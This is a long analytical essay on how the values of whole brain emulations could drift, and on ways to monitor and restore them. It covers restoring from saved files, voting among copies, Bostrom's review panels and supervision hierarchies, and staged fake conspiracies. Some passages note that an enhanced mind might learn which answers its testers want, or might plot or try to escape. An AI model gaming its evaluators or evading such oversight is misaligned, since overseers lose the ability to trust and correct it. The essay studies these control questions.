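Emulated minds might be worse at keeping their values than Gandhi, because he knows what each pill does. Suppose the nurse edits herself once a subjective week, to improve her memory or to need less rest, and each edit also removes 1% of her remaining concern for patients. If her tests of her own values are accurate to within 3%, they would miss each change. After 70 edits she has about half of her original concern, since $0.99^{70} \approx 0.49$. At 1,000 times human speed, those 70 weeks take less than 12 hours. She could catch the change by comparing herself with the woman who was scanned instead of with last week's version, but by then the loss might not trouble her much.

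Real edits wouldn't all change her concern for patients in the same direction. If they raised and lowered it at random, the changes would partly cancel, and 70 edits of 1% would typically change it by about 8%. For it to fall by half, something must consistently favour edits that reduce it. In Gandhi's case, that is money. In hers, caring about patients might take up attention, so edits that reduce her concern would tend to improve her scores on everything else.

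### Enhancement by trial and error

Early emulations probably wouldn't know even roughly which edits to make, but they could use an evolutionary algorithm to automate the trial and error that Salamon described. The researchers would make many copies of an emulation, change each one slightly at random, test them all on difficult problems, keep the best and repeat.

This requires very little understanding, which also makes it dangerous. The tests measure intelligence, so the researchers would keep a clever copy even if the change that made it clever had also made it colder. They would need to test for values as well, which would be hard to do reliably with poorly understood brains. Many rounds of this might produce a very capable mind with values that the original person would have rejected.

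The method might not work. Most random changes to a brain would presumably do harm, and Hanson expects brains to be too fragile for much progress this way. Those who disagree point out that some people function well after losing an entire hemisphere. That is good evidence that a brain can survive large changes, but much weaker evidence about how often a random change makes a brain smarter. Another objection is that anyone who understood intelligence well enough to enhance an emulation could build an AI from scratch. This is less convincing, since natural selection produced human intelligence without anyone understanding how it works.

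If it did work, the outcome might differ from what people usually fear from AI, because an enhanced emulation would start with human values and might lose only some of them. The future could then be much worse than people hope but much better than extinction. It could also be worse than extinction if the mind kept a human appetite for power or cruelty but lost its compassion.

Who volunteers could add to the risk. The first scans would probably destroy the brain, so they would attract people with a high tolerance for danger. Running the algorithm would also create many psychologically broken copies, so the only emulations willing to run it on copies of themselves would be those who weren't horrified by this. Neither group seems likely to be especially careful about preserving values.

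One proposal is to leave a long time between rounds of self-improvement. After each round, the improved minds would spend years studying the algorithm and working out how to reduce the damage to their values in the next. Eventually they might be able to improve themselves with very little further drift, possibly before their values had changed too much. They could also stop when they were only somewhat smarter than people and use their abilities to design a safe AI from scratch.

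Each round would take a good deal of subjective time, because the only known way to find out how well a brain solves hard problems is to give it time to solve them. Unmodified emulations running at the same speed could watch and object.

But going slowly only helps if everybody does it. A group that skipped the years of study would have smarter minds sooner, and so anyone able to modify emulations would have to accept the same limits. That is an argument for strict regulation, or for leaving the technology with a single owner, who would then have to be trustworthy. (Competition between clans would put pressure on any such agreement.)

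Long generations also give minds more time to change while they study. Ten generations of ten subjective years each make a century. At the yearly rate of 0.98 used earlier, the correlation with the original scores would by then be about 0.13, or 0.57 if half of the variation is permanent. The researchers could avoid some of this change by passing their notes to fresh copies of themselves from the start of each round. Those copies would have to trust their older selves' conclusions, including that the next edit was safe.

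## How competition between copies selects for some values

A population's values could shift even if every emulated mind kept its own, as happened when employers ordered 900 more copies of the nurse's colleague. Competition could have the same effect month after month without anyone intending it. A type of mind might spread because it copies itself more readily, or because it earns more on the same hardware.

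### Thirteen months to a majority

Say that 1% of minds belong to clans that make a copy whenever the copy could earn its keep, and that these clans double in size every month. The other 99% dislike the thought of a copy scraping by on low wages, so they copy less often and double every two months. After $t$ months, the ratio of willing minds ($W$) to reluctant ones ($R$) is

$$\frac{W}{R} = \frac{1 \times 2^{t}}{99 \times 2^{t/2}} = \frac{2^{t/2}}{99}$$

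The two groups are the same size when $2^{t/2} = 99$, which takes about 13 months. After about 27 months, the willing clans outnumber the others 99 to 1 and make up 99% of the population, although no mind has changed its view of copying.

How rare the willing minds are at first makes surprisingly little difference. They reach half the population in 20 months if they start as one in a thousand, and in 40 months if they start as one in a million. The gap between the growth rates matters much more. If the reluctant minds doubled every 1.1 months instead of every two, the original 1% would need about six years to reach half.

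The example assumes that anyone may copy a mind that agrees to be copied, that no shared rules limit copying, and that copies inherit the original's willingness. The last assumption can hold even though a willing mind that runs fast could become reluctant within a month, because a clan can make its new copies from an old saved file.

The example also needs an enormous number of computers. A population that starts at a million minds would grow to about 196 million by the time the groups are equal, and to 970 billion by the time the willing clans reach 99%. Computer shortages would slow every clan's growth long before that, and then earnings would matter more than willingness.

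Suppose it costs $100 a day to rent the hardware for one emulation, and an ordinary emulated bookkeeper earns exactly that. Each bookkeeper in a new clan gets 5% more done on the same hardware and earns $105. The clan profits by renting more machines and can afford to bid up to $105 for each. Once it pushes the rent that high, the ordinary bookkeepers are $5 a day short and must live on their savings or stop running. If the new clan gets more done because its members don't care about evenings off, that attitude becomes more common. A human bookkeeper who is 5% slower than her colleagues usually just earns a little less, because her wage is well above what she needs to survive.

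### Which minds would win in the long run

Hanson made an early version of this argument in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He accepts that selection also acts on the values of biological humans, but thinks it is too slow to keep up with a changing economy. A copy can start work at once with the original's values, whereas even the Hutterites, an American religious group that averaged nine children per family for a century, have to raise each child for years, and children can reject their parents' values.

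Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who will agree to be copied if the copy's wages would make its life worth living. She doesn't need savings, since the copy can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. If there are even a few such lawyers, they will keep copying themselves until the wage for contract law falls to about the lowest that any of them will accept. A large share of all contract lawyers could then be copies of one woman. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with extreme or pliable values, because their copies would be the most likely to repay.

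He also qualifies the doubling example. Minds that copy themselves wildly, just because they like having copies, become more numerous for a while but lose out later, since many of their copies are unprofitable. In the long run, selection favours whatever gives a line of copies the highest return on its investments, which can include training and rest. So the willing clans stay ahead only if their extra copies are good investments.

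Selection should also change attitudes to death. Suppose starting a copy costs $1,000, and the copy has a one-in-ten chance of finding work that returns $20,000. If it doesn't find work, it runs out of money and loses its hardware. A clan that starts 1,000 such copies spends $1 million, gets back about $2 million and loses about 900 copies. A clan will probably refuse this investment if its members regard each lost copy as a death, but a clan whose members see the loss as like forgetting an afternoon will accept, and can spend the profit on more copies.

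In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), the bioethicist James Hughes asked how Hanson's scenario, in which competition would weed out anyone who might want a union or a minimum wage, differed from radical social Darwinism. Hanson answered that he was forecasting, not recommending, and that only severe limits on the number of copies could prevent this outcome. Hughes thought the scenario could happen, and he wanted redistribution and regulation to soften it.

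### What people might lose

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes two ways this kind of selection could go badly for the traits people value most, even if the economy and the complexity of its technology kept growing.

In one scenario, emulations gradually hand over parts of their thinking to specialists. An emulation that can buy better arithmetic than its own has no reason to keep that ability, and the same may be true of planning or understanding speech. Eventually the most competitive arrangement might be a network of modules that nobody would recognise as a person. If consciousness depends on having these abilities together in one mind, there might be no conscious beings left to enjoy the wealth the network produces.

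In the other scenario, minds stay whole but stop having fun. Humour, art, dancing and play take time and energy, and Bostrom suggests that they may have evolved partly as displays of intelligence or health. An employer who can test a copy directly doesn't need these displays. They would then take time and energy without helping a mind compete, so minds that had lost interest in them would outcompete minds that hadn't.

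Bostrom presents these as possibilities. Some pleasures would probably survive because they help people work. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's later book on the subject, leaves open whether emulations would be happy working all the time, since happiness may make people work harder and an emulation need not suffer injuries. A sense of humour that keeps a tired team going could be useful enough to survive. The emulated nurse's concern for her patients might survive too, as long as the people paying for her could tell the difference. But if they looked only at the charts, her concern would take up time without earning her anything.

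Something like this has happened before. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes how farming replaced hunting and gathering, even though early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease. Farming fed more people on the same land, and larger groups tended to win fights over territory, so after thousands of years nearly everybody farmed. Assadi thinks hardly anyone would have chosen this.

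Assadi also gives the best reason for doubt: modern societies keep many habits that seem to hold them back. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though it is generally safer. But these habits may last only because people are much richer than survival requires, and because technology changes too fast for selection to catch up. Hanson calls the present a "dreamtime" for this reason, and cites the low birth rates of rich countries as the clearest example of behaviour that selection would not favour. Emulations on near-subsistence wages would have little wealth to sustain such habits, and fast copying would let selection catch up.

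### Clans whose members die for the clan

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would strongly favour emulations that are willing to sacrifice themselves for their clan. He calls a clan of such emulations a superorganism, a word biologists use for ant colonies.

The advantage comes from being able to delete copies freely. People work much better at some hours than at others, depending on how tired, distracted or bored they are. A clan could save an accountant's file when she was working at her best, start a copy from it for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Every task would then be done by an accountant at her best. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. For a longer task, the clan could let one copy learn the background, save it again and use the new file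 for each part of the job. An accountant who wanted to go on living would try to escape rather than accept deletion.

Deletion also limits drift, because a copy that runs for only a day has little time to change. Copies of one file begin with the same loyalties, which the clan can test thoroughly beforehand. The clan could therefore staff a whole army or police force with copies that agree with each other. Shulman says such a force could enforce a liberal constitution or an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

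Some people already hold views that would let them accept being deleted and replaced by a copy. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that she dies. Someone who thinks she would survive might regard being deleted and replaced by a copy made the night before as no worse than waking with no memory of a party. Others might see deletion as death but accept it for a cause, as soldiers do. Selfishness could also lead to loyalty between copies, because an emulation that cares equally about two future copies of herself will want them to care about each other.

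Shulman expects superorganisms to win in an unregulated market by outbidding other minds for hardware. If one country banned them, another might allow them and grow faster. He also imagines a war in which striking first destroys the enemy but kills 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death, whereas a superorganism could replace its lost copies as soon as it had built new computers. But the example leaves out any third power, which could easily conquer a superorganism that had just lost most of its hardware. Even a superorganism might therefore hesitate to strike first.

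In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson agrees that copies of one well-trained worker would cooperate a little better than strangers, but denies that this leads to enormous clans with a single set of values. Shared values have benefits, but evolution and business, despite having had plenty of time, have mostly produced them on small scales. Values are more alike within one brain than within a family, and within a team than within a nation. Hanson suspects that it is hard to keep values the same across a large system because its parts adapt to different circumstances. Shared values also aren't enough for good coordination, since even close friends can struggle to organise a holiday together.

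He also thinks a clan that keeps restarting one file would stop learning. Copies assigned to different jobs become good at different things, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. Shulman's method of saving a copy again after it has learned something partly solves this. But each new file is a slightly different person whose loyalty the clan would have to test again, and with enough new files the clan would have the variety it was trying to avoid.

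Hanson also objects that property and contracts can achieve most of the same gains. Before making a copy, an emulation could agree that the copy will start with a certain amount of money and end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Superorganisms would need property rights anyway to stop other clans from stealing from them, and they could apply the same rules among their own members with little extra effort.

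This seems right about the size of clans. It has less effect on the forecast about values, because Hanson's contracts also favour minds that accept their own end calmly. He says there would be some selection for this, though probably much less than a superorganism would need. The nurse who insists that each of her copies have a long life is at a disadvantage in both accounts.

### Short lives and farmers' values

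In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes a world in which most emulations are copies of perhaps a thousand people, work most of the time and earn little more than the cost of running them. Many are "spurs", copies that split off to do one task. The blog Computational Complexity (2016) explains that a spur might work for only a few minutes, but can then have a long retirement on slow, cheap hardware instead of being deleted. An emulation that could accept neither retirement nor deletion after a short task would have to do its tasks one after another while its competitors did theirs in parallel.

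Hanson also expects emulations to return to what he calls farmer values. In *Forage vs Farm Future*, he argues that farming required people to do things that came unnaturally to foragers, and that religion, honour and politeness helped make them do it. These pressures weakened as people grew rich, and people drifted back towards foragers' attitudes. Poor emulations would feel the pressures again, and would care more about self-sacrifice, self-control, religion and hard work, and less about novelty, tolerance and self-expression. A religious emulation might, for instance, accept deletion more easily when a better version of itself was ready.

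The evidence that low wages would make emulations more traditional comes mainly from comparing rich and poor societies today. But poor people are often hungry, ill or afraid of becoming so, and Hanson says that emulations need not be. If fear and illness are what make poor societies more traditional, low wages alone might not have the same effect on emulations.

Oesterheld, in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, collects the book's predictions about values and adds several of his own. They include the following:

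| Feature of an emulation's life | Possible effect on its values |
|---|---|
| It has no use for farm animals or animal testing | More concern for animals |
| Its original agreed to create it | Less resentment at existing |
| Its clan makes many short-lived copies | Moral concern for clans more than individuals |
| It suffers little, since software controls its surroundings | Less concern about suffering |
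| It has no children | More compassion towards others |
| It exists because of a particular job | Less need for an ethical cause to give life meaning |
| It can visit virtual parks and doesn't depend on ecosystems | Less concern for nature |
| It is subjectively 50 or older | Less support for war |

Oesterheld warns that these arguments should shift probabilities "by single percentage points at most". Someone who thought it 50% likely that emulations would care more about animals than people do might move to 52% after reading the first row. He also expects more regulation than Hanson does, which would weaken several of the predictions.

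Combining the rows doesn't help much, because their predictions often conflict. Older minds may be less keen on war, but Hanson's farmer-like minds are more comfortable with it. Those farmer-like minds are also less bothered by violence towards animals, which counts against the prediction in the first row.

Most of the rows are guesses about how circumstances would change each mind, based on patterns among people living now. The prediction that minds will accept short-lived copies has better support, because it doesn't require anyone to change. Some people already have this attitude, and if short-lived copies are profitable, those people will leave more copies. The same is true of being content with little leisure.

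### Whether employers would copy the docile

Hanson assumes that most emulations would be free workers with recognisable human personalities. His colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), thinks this contradicts the rest of Hanson's book. If employers can pick a tiny number of people to copy, Caplan expects them to pick the most "robot-like", humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Almost everything Hanson infers from ordinary human behaviour would then be wrong.

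In a later post, Caplan argues that most emulations would effectively be slaves. Most people wouldn't see them as human, so the law wouldn't protect them, and the humans in charge at the start would choose whom to copy and how to treat the copies. Employers today have selfish reasons to treat workers well, because they don't know exactly how much each worker could do. The people controlling an emulation could find out by running a few dozen test copies with life-or-death incentives. Then they could threaten every other copy with pain if it did less. Since they would have chosen docile people to copy, they would have little reason to fear a revolt.

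Caplan doesn't find this future terrible, because he thinks emulations wouldn't be conscious. He also expects them to be too docile to endanger humans. He doubts that robot-like emulations would form clans, since they would belong to their owners' teams. On this view, employers would select for loyalty to the owner, whereas Shulman's superorganisms are loyal to their own copies.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson accepts that emulations might be somewhat more submissive than workers today. But American, French and German men averaged 68 to 75 hours of work a week between about 1820 and 1850, and they still had recognisable personalities. He thinks threats of pain help only with routine, physical work, whereas emulations would mostly be copies of extremely productive people, who don't produce good ideas under torture. Caplan counters that Stalin's nuclear scientists built a bomb while fearing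 execution if they failed.

Hanson argues in *The Future of Slavery* that, historically, owners who needed slaves to do complex work often gave them more freedom and let them keep part of their earnings, because close control damaged their motivation. He also argues that investors would usually do better to hold a worker's debt than to own her, since a debtor chooses her own work and has a reason to do it well. Hansen (2016) objects in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* that some of Hanson's historical claims are wrong and others disputable, so the argument about motivation is probably more reliable than the historical evidence.

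Hanson adds that the first scans would be destructive, so the first people scanned would either have volunteered, expecting decent treatment, or have been killed against their will. This reasoning applies only to the earliest emulations, and Hanson admits that attitudes to slavery could change later. He also concedes that if the law allowed slavery, copies of one enslaved worker could fill every job in which slavery was efficient. This could happen even if nearly everyone else were treated well.

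Fast emulations would be harder for an owner to supervise. In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey points out that an owner who checked on them once a day would leave them alone for several subjective years at a time, rather like sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. The owner could use equally fast emulations as overseers, but would then have to trust the overseers.

Caplan says in *Robin's Turing Test* that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them. Hanson replies in *My Caplan Turing Test* that docility could be such a high priority only if rebellions were frequent and costly, in which case free workers would have the advantage.

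But docility doesn't have to be a high priority for employers to select for it, if they can do so without giving up much skill. Suppose an employer wants someone in the top thousandth of humanity for docility and the top millionth for skill. If the two traits are unrelated, about eight people alive today qualify, and the employer needs only one to copy. Hanson's argument therefore works only if docility makes people worse at their jobs. He reports that docile people tend to be more neurotic, which lowers productivity, and more agreeable, which may raise it a little. These are averages, and an employer choosing one person out of billions would be looking for an exception.

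In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson says that the most productive people he knows are not remotely robot-like. This is some evidence that docility conflicts with skill, though these people had to compete for their positions, and ambition helps with that. An employer who owned a worker wouldn't need her to be ambitious. The conflict is probably strongest in jobs such as research and management, where a good worker often has to tell her boss that he is wrong. Employers might then choose docile clans for routine jobs and more independent clans for jobs like research and management, so copies in different occupations would have very different values from the start.

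## Ways to hold values fixed, and what they cost

An employer who can use saved files to fill a department with docile workers could also use them to preserve a good mind's values. If the emulated nurse has changed for the worse after ten subjective years, the hospital can stop her and restart her from the file it saved on her first day. Most other proposals for keeping an emulation's values steady are variations on this method or ways to tell when it is needed.

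### How often to restore, and from which file

Suppose again that emulations' scores on some value have a true yearly correlation of 0.98, with no permanent part. After five subjective years, their correlation with the originals' scores falls to $0.98^5 \approx 0.90$. A hospital that wants to keep this correlation at 0.9 or above must therefore restore its emulations every five subjective years, which is a little under two days at a thousand times human speed.

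Each restoration also erases what the nurse has learned. If she needs a year to learn the job, she does useful work for four of every five years. Restoring her every two years would keep the correlation at 0.96, but she would spend half her time relearning.

The hospital could instead save her again after her training and restore her to that file. But medicine changes, so it will have to retrain her and save new files, each containing whatever drift happened since the last. After 50 updates, each adding a year of learning to the previous file, the correlation with the first file is $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$, however often the hospital restored her in between. Long-run drift therefore depends on how often the hospital updates the file, but without updates her medical knowledge becomes more and more out of date.

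She could leave notes for her restored self. A note that drug B causes less pain than drug A would work well. It would be much harder to write down what she learned from sitting with several hundred dying people, and if she succeeded, reading the note might change her restored self's values just as the experience had changed hers.

Short-lived copies like those in Shulman's clans avoid almost all gradual drift. But a nurse who is replaced by a fresh copy each day won't notice that a patient has been getting quieter for a fortnight. Short lives also don't prevent sudden changes in values. Someone who finds an argument or a bribe that turns one copy against the hospital can use it again on the next day's copy, who has the same weaknesses and no memory of the first attempt.

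For some jobs, forgetting is an advantage. Shulman imagines two states that want to ban a dangerous technology but don't trust each other. They could send joint teams of inspectors, made up of copies from each side's clan, to look everywhere in both countries. Any inspector could raise the alarm independently, but only in short public messages, to make it hard to pass on anything in code. The states would regularly restore the inspectors from their saved files, so neither side would need to fear that the inspectors would use military secrets they had seen.

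### Who holds the file

The nurse could keep a saved file of herself and restore it when necessary, but she would use her current values to decide whether to do so. If she had come to love tidy charts, she would refuse to go back for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill. So before her values drift, she has to give somebody else the power to restore her.

Whoever has that power decides which version of her counts as the correct one. Suppose she discovers one night that the hospital has been falsifying records, and tells her manager she will report it. He can restore her to the previous evening, move her to another ward and call it correcting drift, and she will never know. Salamon compared placing emulations in carefully tested roles to the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. She thought such control could go further with emulations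 than ever before, though moral objections might prevent it.

The hospital could share the power to restore the nurse with her clan and a court, so that all three would have to agree. That would stop the manager from acting alone, but it wouldn't help the nurse if all three found her inconvenient.

### Comparing copies and protecting the file

Restoring every copy on a fixed schedule wastes a lot of learning if most copies are fine. A hospital running many copies of the nurse could instead ask them all the same questions every month and examine any copy whose answers differ from the rest.

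Voting among copies works well if they drift independently. If each of three copies has a 1% chance of going badly wrong in a year, the chance that at least two do, and outvote the third, is about 0.03%. If a single cause affects all three, such as a faulty learning rule or the ordinary effects of age, the chance is still 1%, and the copies will agree with each other throughout. Comparing them with a newly started copy of the original file would reveal a shared change, but somebody would still have to decide whether the changed copies have gone wrong or have noticed something the original missed.

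The saved file needs protection too, because storage devices occasionally flip a bit. The simplest form of error correction is to store several copies of every bit and regularly reset any that disagree with the majority. Suppose the file has $10^{15}$ bits, each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, and repairs happen yearly. A single copy would pick up about a billion errors a year. With three copies, a bit is lost only if at least two of its copies flip between repairs, which happens to about 3,000 bits a year. With five copies, at least three must flip, which happens to about one bit a century.

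Error correction can keep a stored copy unchanged, so storage is the easy part of the problem. It can't do this for a running emulation, which has to change in order to learn, because nothing in the data shows which changes are mistakes. It also preserves any faults in the original scan.

### Bostrom's review panels

In his book on superintelligence, Bostrom proposes a way to make emulations cleverer while checking whether each enhancement corrupts their values. Engineers first apply a small enhancement to a few emulations. A panel of emulations who haven't had it then studies the results. If the panel finds that the enhancement hasn't corrupted anyone's values, the others get it too. If it has, the altered emulations receive no more enhancements and lose their say in important decisions. There would be few of them, so they would have little chance of seizing power.

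The scheme is only as good as the panel's tests. The panel can try these out beforehand only on minds no cleverer than its own members, and an enhanced emulation might work out which answers they want. Small steps make this less likely, but they also let through changes too small to detect, like the edits that each reduced the nurse's concern by 1%. Bostrom would therefore keep some unmodified originals on the panel through many rounds, with the power to reverse earlier steps. The originals don't share the enhanced minds' drift, but they understand less of those minds' reasoning with every round, and the judges one step behind who can still follow it may have drifted too.

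Bostrom also considers permanent supervision, in which one police emulation watches every two workers, one special officer watches every two police, and so on. For 1,000 workers, that means 500 police, 250 special officers and so on, or about 1,000 supervisors in total, which roughly doubles the computing needed. With one supervisor for every ten subordinates, it would add only about 11%. A supervisor could listen to a subordinate's private thoughts, stage a fake conspiracy to see whether he joins, and pause him or return him to an earlier state. Bostrom thinks this might work even if each level were somewhat less intelligent than the one below, but he isn't sure.

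He also suggests adjusting an emulation's motives with digital equivalents of drugs, which researchers could test much more easily on software than on people. Existing drugs can make someone calmer or less hungry, but returning a person to a particular set of values would take far more precision.

### Institutions that never forget their purpose

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman applied these methods to whole institutions in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argued that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any set of goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They call a feature of the world locked in once an event has greatly reduced the range of ways that feature might turn out in the long run, even if it can still change. For example, if one country came to dominate the world, its government might change many times afterwards, but most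 other possible futures would be ruled out.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a dominant power might preserve its constitution. It builds an AGI whose goal is to enforce that constitution and makes every military and police robot loyal to it. It stores copies of the AGI in several places. Because the working versions change as they learn, the power regularly restarts the original to check that they are still faithful. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever the Supreme Court has to interpret the American constitution.

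Emulations would be harder to use in this way than an AGI whose goals were stored in a separate file. Finnveden and his co-authors note that people seem to store their values across many habits and intuitions, so new experiences might shift them. Regular restarts would therefore matter more for an emulated judge. But she would have to learn about a case before ruling on it, just as Madison would need a long explanation of drones before he could say anything useful about them. Whoever wrote the explanation could influence the ruling, and a judge who spent a year studying would no longer be quite the same as the original.

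MacAskill thinks a future regime could make its values permanent, despite the usual objection that many past leaders tried and failed. He compares history to a roulette ball, which is unpredictable until it settles. Regimes have changed because rulers died, inventions upset the balance of power and rivals attacked. A digital ruler need not die, and if Stalin had been able to upload himself in the 1950s, copies of him could have filled the Politburo and the army. Inventions will become rarer if there is eventually little left to invent, and a world government would have no outside rivals.

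MacAskill adds that a government need not secure its power forever at the outset. It could secure ten years, use them to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It requires the risk of failure to fall with each period. If every period carried a 5% risk, the government would have a 60% chance of surviving the first ten, which cover about 10,000 years, and would almost certainly fall eventually. Better prediction and surveillance might reduce the risk quickly enough, but nobody has experience of a government that has no rivals and whose members never die. Critics such as Hanson worry that a world government would decay. Restarting the founders might preserve the government's goals, but it wouldn't keep the government competent.

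MacAskill is not certain that lock-in will happen. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the long-term future will be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

### Whether values should stay put

The case for stability is strongest if the alternative is the competition described earlier, which could remove humour, leisure or even consciousness without anybody choosing it. Shulman expects clans near subsistence to adopt changes that raise output even at the risk of causing insanity or altering values. Any rule against such changes would need enforcers whose own values could be relied on not to drift.

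On the other hand, people have often been wrong about what matters. Bostrom mentions that medieval crowds watched for entertainment as political prisoners were tortured to death, and that law and custom fully supported slavery in the American South about 150 years ago. If emulations had existed then, a saved copy of a respected judge might still be defending slavery today. Our own values probably contain comparable mistakes.

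MacAskill describes several ways moral learning could stop. It may depend on new generations forming their own views, as the physicist Max Planck suggested scientific progress does. If parents and companies could choose the values of every new mind, that source of change would disappear. A dictator would never have to hear an opposing argument. Believers, perhaps under pressure to prove their loyalty, might edit themselves so that no later evidence could shake their faith.

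A weakness of the historical argument is that we judge the past by our present values. Any change looks like progress to those who have been through it, and a population that had drifted into cruelty would think its ancestors had been sentimental. Whether a change is good depends on why it happened. Suppose the nurse comes to believe that patients should be free to refuse treatment. If she believes this because she has listened to them for 20 years, restoring her would destroy something valuable. If she believes it because refusals shorten her shift, restoring her might be a good idea. Both she and an outsider could easily mistake one reason for the other.

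One compromise is to preserve a way of changing values instead of the values themselves. For example, the hospital could start a fresh copy of the nurse every ten subjective years, let the older nurse explain how and why her views had changed, and keep only the changes the fresh copy accepted. The fresh copy might accept too many changes, because the older nurse would have had a decade to improve her arguments, though a stubborn copy would accept too few.

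Some people doubt that anyone should try to control how values change. Hanson has accused people who worry about AI risk of wanting too much control over the values that shape the future, and thinks it matters more that humans and future minds share a law they can all accept. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, finds parts of this critique unconvincing but thinks it points to a real discomfort. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends keeping options open for now, for example by slowing the development of superintelligence. That seems wise while nobody can reliably tell learning from drift, though lock-in escape velocity also begins with measures meant to be temporary.

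### Emma

All these methods treat the emulation as something to be managed, but it may have interests of its own. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) explores this conflict through the story of Emma, an emulation created in about 2080 by a fictional company, OpenMind.

Emma starts as an average of brain scans from thousands of volunteers. At first she is too confused to have beliefs or desires, and the company adjusts her by trial and error for the equivalent of several million years before she can think coherently. It then tests her in virtual worlds, often letting her believe she has escaped. When she makes a choice it dislikes, it erases her memory, alters her and tests her again. It also erases her memory regularly even when she behaves well, so that she has no time to plot. The company induces stress or fear whenever she has forbidden thoughts, until she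 stops having them. It also makes her averse to reflecting on her own values.

The company also restores Emma during her working life. Her performance falls sharply if she runs for more than a hundred subjective years, and the company finds that she does paperwork best when she thinks she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday. Before the company fully releases her, her copies spend about ten billion subjective years in testing.

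Bradley and Saad argue that the company plausibly wrongs her in ten ways. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys copies of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her constantly, exploits her work, confines her, stunts her abilities and gives her no political voice. It may also harm her in ways no human can imagine.

Many obvious remedies fail or cause new problems. Keeping backups reduces the destruction but creates more minds, and somebody has to preserve the backups. The company would have to deceive Emma to find out what she would do if she thought she was free. It can't get her consent to the process that shapes what she will consent to. Giving her pleasure to make up for her suffering doesn't undo the wrong, and pleasure for one copy does nothing for another the company has already deleted.

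Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to put the probability that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50% or more. They argue that even a 1% probability would be enough to require a justification, since 1% of ten billion years is 100 million years.

They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such minds, and that people should wait until they have resolved the ethical problems. They suggest a global moratorium or, if that is unrealistic, measures such as bans on certain designs, legal protection, and taxes on treatment that would be wrong if the system had moral interests. They don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible, and they don't recommend creating emulations and leaving them unaligned.

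How far this applies to the nurse depends on how much correction she needs. Emma has no original whose values she could inherit, so the company has to build them, and much of her suffering comes from that. A scanned nurse would already have values. She could also agree before the scan to surveillance, restoration and even occasional deception, much as patients in a drug trial agree that they may get a placebo. This avoids the problem of asking for consent too late, as with Emma. But Bradley and Saad also argue that consent has to last, and the nurse may feel differently after 50 years.

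Some of the ten wrongs might also be less serious for an emulation than for a person. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn against simply applying current human norms to digital minds. For example, deleting a copy after ten minutes may not wrong her if she regards it as forgetting. It is much harder to think of a norm that would excuse deliberately keeping her afraid for years.

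Bostrom would address the ethical problem by using only volunteers, housing them comfortably, giving them plenty of rest and letting them withdraw at any time. The project would store those who withdrew and promise to restart them in better conditions once the danger had passed. But an emulation can't withdraw from a test she doesn't know she is in, so the project would have to give up some of its most informative tests or limit the right to leave. Comfort and rest also use computing time. Bostrom thinks a well-funded project without close rivals could provide them, but that a project in a tight race might not be able to unless its rivals had to provide them too.

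## How preferences are inferred from choices

A hospital needs to know what the emulated nurse's values are before it can tell whether they have drifted or whether to restore her. It could ask her, but she might not know, or might have a reason to lie. The main alternative is to watch what she does and infer the preferences that would explain it. Economists have done this since Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1938, and machine learning researchers took it up around 2000.

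### Choices that fit together

Samuelson's method, revealed preference, starts from purchases. If someone buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she likes the first at least as much as the second. If the second was cheaper, she likes the first more, provided she always has a use for the money left over.

Suppose apples cost $1 and pears cost $2 when the nurse goes shopping before her scan. She buys one apple and two pears for $5, though two apples and one pear would have cost only $4. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys two apples and one pear for $5, though one apple and two pears would have cost only $4. Her first choice implies that she prefers the basket with more pears, and her second implies the opposite, so no fixed ranking of the baskets fits both choices.

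With more purchases, the contradiction can run through a longer chain, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The chain is a contradiction if it leads back to the basket where it began, she could have afforded each basket when she bought the one before it, and at least one of them would have cost less than the one she bought instead. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases fits a utility function that has no jumps and gives a higher score for more of everything if and only if the list contains no such cycle.

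Afriat's theorem also turns the question into arithmetic. Give each purchase $i$ a utility $U_i$ and a positive number $\lambda_i$, which stands for the value of an extra dollar on that trip. The purchases fit a utility function exactly when there are numbers that satisfy, for every pair of purchases,

$$U_j \le U_i + \lambda_i\,(p_i \cdot x_j - p_i \cdot x_i)$$

Here $p_i \cdot x_j$ is what basket $j$ would have cost at the prices of trip $i$. For the nurse's two trips this gives $U_2 \le U_1 - \lambda_1$ and $U_1 \le U_2 - \lambda_2$. Each basket would need a lower utility than the other, which is impossible. A computer can run the same check on thousands of purchases.

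Passing the test may reveal very little about her preferences. Suppose she had bought the $4 basket on each trip instead. The other basket cost $5 both times, so she never turned down a basket she could have bought for the same money. Her purchases are consistent, but they fit a utility function that ranks the apple basket higher just as well as one that ranks it lower.

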